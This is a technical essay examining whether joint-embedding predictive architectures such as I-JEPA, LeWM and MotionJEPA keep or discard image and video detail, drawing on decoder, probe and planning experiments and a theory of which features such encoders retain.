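The I-JEPA paper infers that whatever changes between samples is information that the representation doesn't contain. That doesn't follow, because a decoder may fail to use information that is in the vector. Bordes and colleagues state a similar rule, but one of their experiments shows how it can fail. They gave RCDM a DINO vector for a colour-coded map of a street scene, which was very different from the photographs on which both networks had trained. The samples were poor. They then trained a new RCDM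 on such maps, with the same frozen encoder, and its samples matched the original closely. Anyone who had seen only the first samples would have wrongly concluded that DINO had discarded the layout of the street.

Averaging is a second problem. The I-JEPA model in these tests produces 256 patch vectors per picture, but the decoder received only their average. A patch of grass in one corner contributes 1/256 of that average, so the average could easily lose the individual blades even if the patch's own vector described them well. In that case, a system that keeps all 256 vectors would still have the detail. The paper reports no attempt to decode the full set.

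Embedding the samples again would help show whether the decoder is weak or the encoder has discarded detail. If two samples with different backgrounds had nearly the same I-JEPA vector, the encoder would barely distinguish those backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues did a similar check on their own encoders, comparing each sample's vector with those of 50,000 photographs. For the self-supervised encoders, the nearest was almost always the photograph that the sample came from. That photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16, compared with 5.65 for an encoder trained on category labels. RCDM doesn't search for a matching vector as Vec2Text does, so the match is less circular than Vec2Text's cosine similarity. But identifying one photograph among 50,000 requires only about 16 bits, and the experiments with noise on text embeddings suggest that much of the detail may lie in differences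 far too small to change the nearest neighbour.

### The score stays and the ball goes

The clearest evidence that these encoders discard detail comes from JEPAs trained on video. LeWorldModel (LeWM) embeds each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers and learns to predict the next frame's vector from recent vectors and the actions taken. To prevent collapse, an extra loss term spreads the vectors into a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM and several alternatives on three simple games, froze the encoders and tried to recover each game's state from the vectors.

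The table gives the squared error of probes, small networks that each learn to predict one property, such as the ball's position. The error is scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. "Inverse dynamics" refers to SMWM, a method that learns to infer the action from two consecutive embeddings.

| Encoder | Pong: ball | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Dino: dinosaur | Golf: ball | Golf: wooden background |
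|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.989 | 0.653 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.942 | 0.084 |
| LeWM, tuned for each game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.751 | 0.909 | 0.110 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 1.003 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The probe can locate the Pong ball fairly well from the output of LeWM's untrained encoder, but not at all after the encoder is trained with the default settings. A weak probe is less likely to explain this failure, because the same kind of probe succeeded on vectors of the same length from the untrained encoder and from MotionJEPA. In practice, LeWM's training removed information that the untrained network had passed on, although a very faint trace of the ball could have escaped the probe.

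An encoder can learn a detail and then lose it later in training. In the Dino game, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1.0 after 20,000. The training loss did not reveal this change.

These encoders are all trained without a decoder, but they keep different things. LeWM tends to keep whatever changes slowly. Inverse dynamics keeps what the player controls, which includes the bats in Pong and the ball in Golf. MotionJEPA keeps almost everything in these games. It adds a second encoder that embeds the difference between two consecutive frames, and a small network that learns to predict this embedding from the two frames' vectors, so the vectors have to contain whatever moved. This training never reconstructs pixels, so an encoder can learn to keep detail without a decoder.

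Settings also affect how much detail an encoder keeps. When Karmann and colleagues raised the weight of LeWM's anti-collapse term from 0.09 to 100, the model kept the bats and most of the information about the ball in Pong. Tuning helped much less on the other two games.

Karmann and colleagues also trained an image decoder on frozen vectors from four robot-control and navigation tasks. These tasks normally have plain backgrounds, but the researchers added a different picture of wood to each recording, which stayed still throughout. The images decoded from LeWM's vectors often showed the static scene well but the objects that mattered for the task only faintly. On two of the tasks, they largely lost the arrangement of the objects. MotionJEPA's images showed the moving objects more clearly and kept the broad look of the background, but lost most of the wood's fine grain.

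This is almost the opposite of what the lawn example suggests. The wood is irrelevant to the task but perfectly predictable from one frame to the next, so training on prediction gives the encoder no reason to drop it. The results show that an unimportant detail can still be predictable. However, the researchers chose these conditions to expose the problem their method addresses, and the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary video.

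### Why a JEPA might keep a traffic light

Levy and colleagues offer a theory of which features a JEPA keeps. In their notation, adapted here, an encoder $\phi$ and a predictor $g$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\phi(x_t))-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert_2^2+\lambda R,$$

where $x_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$ and $R$ is a term that prevents collapse. The encoder appears on both sides of the prediction. It can therefore reduce the error by leaving out whatever the predictor gets wrong, while $R$ stops it from leaving out everything.

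Earlier researchers had judged each feature by its own predictability. Levy and colleagues argue that the encoder selects features as a set. If $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set with the largest mutual information between its present and its next values,

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

among all the sets that fill the space available in the vector. The same choice minimises the sum of two kinds of uncertainty about the set's next values. One kind would remain even if the predictor could see the whole scene. The other arises because the encoder left out something that would have helped.

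Suppose a vector can hold two features, each with two equally likely values. In the recorded scene, a traffic light changes at random, and at each step a cyclist rides or stops depending on the light's previous colour. The scene also contains a flickering lamp that affects nothing and two background details that never change within a recording.

| Features kept | Uncertainty nobody could remove | Uncertainty caused by what the encoder left out | Total |
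|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and flickering lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Cyclist and traffic light | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two background details | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The light and the lamp are equally unpredictable, but the light is worth encoding because it predicts the cyclist. The encoder would still favor the two background details over both. If the vector had room for only two features, it would keep the background and lose the cyclist, much as LeWM kept the wood and lost the objects in front of it.

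To test the theory, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on collages of two small photographs and a coloured light, using vectors of only three numbers. They replaced one photograph at each step and varied how often the light's colour determined which one. The light always changed at random, but probes recovered its colour more accurately as it became more useful for predicting the photographs. In another experiment, making one pair of photographs more predictable weakened the representation of a second pair that had not changed. Whether an encoder keeps a detail can therefore depend on what else is in the scene.

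The theory implies that such a model can discard the most important detail in a scene. Levy and colleagues describe a study by Pendharkar in which a randomly changing cue determined which action would earn a reward. The cue predicted nothing else that the model could see, so the training objective favored dropping it, and the JEPA's vector hardly contained it.

Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how far the theory applies to large models. It assumes ideal training and a vector too small to hold everything. LeWM's vector had 192 numbers, while the positions and scores in its game of Pong can be described with six, so a lack of space doesn't obviously explain why the vector left out the ball. The theory also concerns prediction from one moment to the next, whereas I-JEPA predicts some parts of a still image from others and prevents collapse in a different way.

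### Does reconstruction keep the noise?

If predicting embeddings filters out unpredictable detail, an encoder trained to reconstruct its input should be worse at filtering it out. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tested this idea on a small artificial system. A signal of four numbers follows a smooth, repeating path, while separate interference, also four numbers, drifts more randomly. The encoder receives a 20-number mixture of the two and compresses it to four numbers. The researchers measured how well a linear probe could recover the signal.

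As the interference grew stronger, the score of a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input, fell to about zero, while the JEPA's score stayed high. In a linear system like this, four numbers can't hold both the signal and the interference, so the JEPA must have dropped most of the interference. This supports the claim that predicting embeddings tends to remove noise, at least when the embedding is too small to hold both signal and noise.

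Potapov and colleagues doubted that reconstruction caused the autoencoder's failure. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and ranks them by the amount of variation. With strong interference, the first four directions did about as badly as the autoencoder. The next four contained the signal and did better than the JEPA. An encoder that kept eight numbers would have had both sets. The autoencoder failed because it could keep only four numbers and used them for whatever varied most.

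They then built an autoencoder with a longer vector, which reconstructs the input from all of the numbers and learns to select four of them for prediction. It matched or outperformed the JEPA at most noise levels but had some trouble when there was no interference. The results varied considerably between runs, and nobody knows whether the design would work on real images. Still, the results suggest that a model can separate predictable from unpredictable detail without discarding either.

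### Can text encoders and CLIP settle the question?

GTR-base, OpenAI's text encoders and CLIP also learned their final embeddings without a decoder, and inversion recovers a great deal from them. An encoder therefore doesn't have to lose detail just because its training doesn't require reconstruction. These results don't establish that JEPAs keep their detail too, because the training objectives differ in a way that matters.

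Contrastive training rewards an encoder for telling inputs apart. It gives the encoder little incentive to retain exact wording, because identifying an input's partner in a batch of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. But it also doesn't penalize information about wording that leaves the similarities between embeddings unchanged, so that information can survive from the encoder's earlier training as a language model. In a JEPA, by contrast, an unpredictable detail increases the prediction error whenever it appears in the target.

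I-JEPA complicates this contrast because it penalizes unpredictable detail only indirectly. Its target encoder follows a running average of the context encoder's weights, so training never directly pushes it to drop what the predictor got wrong. Karmann and colleagues tried a related change on LeWM, stopping the prediction error from updating the encoder through the target. Average probe error fell from 0.66 to 0.17 on Pong but rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on Dino, so the change didn't reliably protect detail.

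A GTR-base vector can also hold far more information than a 32-token passage contains, whereas an averaged image vector is much smaller than its image and can't retain everything. I-JEPA's patch grids are as large as CLIP's, and inverting CLIP's has produced recognisable scenes and faces. But CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which rewards keeping some of that detail.

A better test of I-JEPA would use details that neither the surroundings nor a decoder's prior could predict. Someone could print random strings on photographs, embed the images with I-JEPA, and train a decoder on the full grid of patch vectors. If the decoder reliably recovered strings it had not seen in training, that would show that I-JEPA keeps unpredictable detail. If it failed, the same decoder design could be trained on grids from a masked autoencoder and an untrained network to check whether the decoder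 was at fault. None of the work on I-JEPA, MotionJEPA or predictive closure includes this experiment.

### Looking inside a model with a decoder

Researchers can inspect a JEPA even if its developers didn't train a decoder with it. They can freeze the encoder and train a decoder afterwards, as Bordes and colleagues and Karmann and colleagues did. They should train the decoder on the kind of images it will reconstruct, because RCDM failed on street maps until it was trained on them. They also need the usual controls for the decoder's prior. With those controls, a reconstruction can show that a model has kept something its developers assumed it would discard, such as a face in the background.

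A model that plans ahead relies on its own predictions of future embeddings, so an inspector also has to decode those predictions, which can be poorer than the encoder's output. For MotionJEPA, the probe's error for the rotating cross, an obstacle in Golf, rose from 0.08 on embeddings of real frames to 0.35 on predicted ones.

Recovering a detail doesn't show that the model uses it, as the results of Karmann and colleagues illustrate. In the Reacher task, a program must move a two-jointed robot arm to a target, with one of the wooden backgrounds behind it. The table compares what probes recovered from each encoder with how often a planner based on that encoder succeeded. LeWM-Flat is a version of LeWM that also spreads out the vectors from different moments of a recording.

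| Encoder | Error in the first joint's angle (radians) | Error in the fingertip's position | Error in the target's position | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.74 | 0.126 | 0.052 | 5.2% |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.16 | 0.166 | 0.125 | 49.2% |
| LeWM-Flat | 0.11 | 0.074 | 0.121 | 49.2% |
| MotionJEPA | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 71.2% |

(Success is for plans of 25 steps. The inverse-dynamics encoder here is a variant of the one in the games.)

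MotionJEPA does best on every measure, but the other encoders rank differently on probe accuracy and planning success. The probes recovered all three properties more accurately from LeWM than from the inverse-dynamics encoder, yet the planner succeeded almost ten times as often with inverse dynamics. LeWM-Flat and inverse dynamics had the same success rate, although their joint-angle errors differed by a factor of ten. A planner that compares whole embeddings may respond mainly to whatever changes them most. In LeWM that could be the wood, even if a probe can still recover some information about the arm.

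Karmann and colleagues therefore use probes to describe what the vectors contain and test control separately. To find out whether a planner uses a particular detail, a researcher would have to change that detail in the vector and see whether the plan changes. Bordes and colleagues showed that such edits are possible in principle. They took the vector for a picture of a dog wearing clothes and set to zero the numbers it shared with similar pictures. RCDM then produced clothes without a dog. Making the same kind of edit just before the vector reaches a planner could show whether the planner depends on the detail that the decoder displays.
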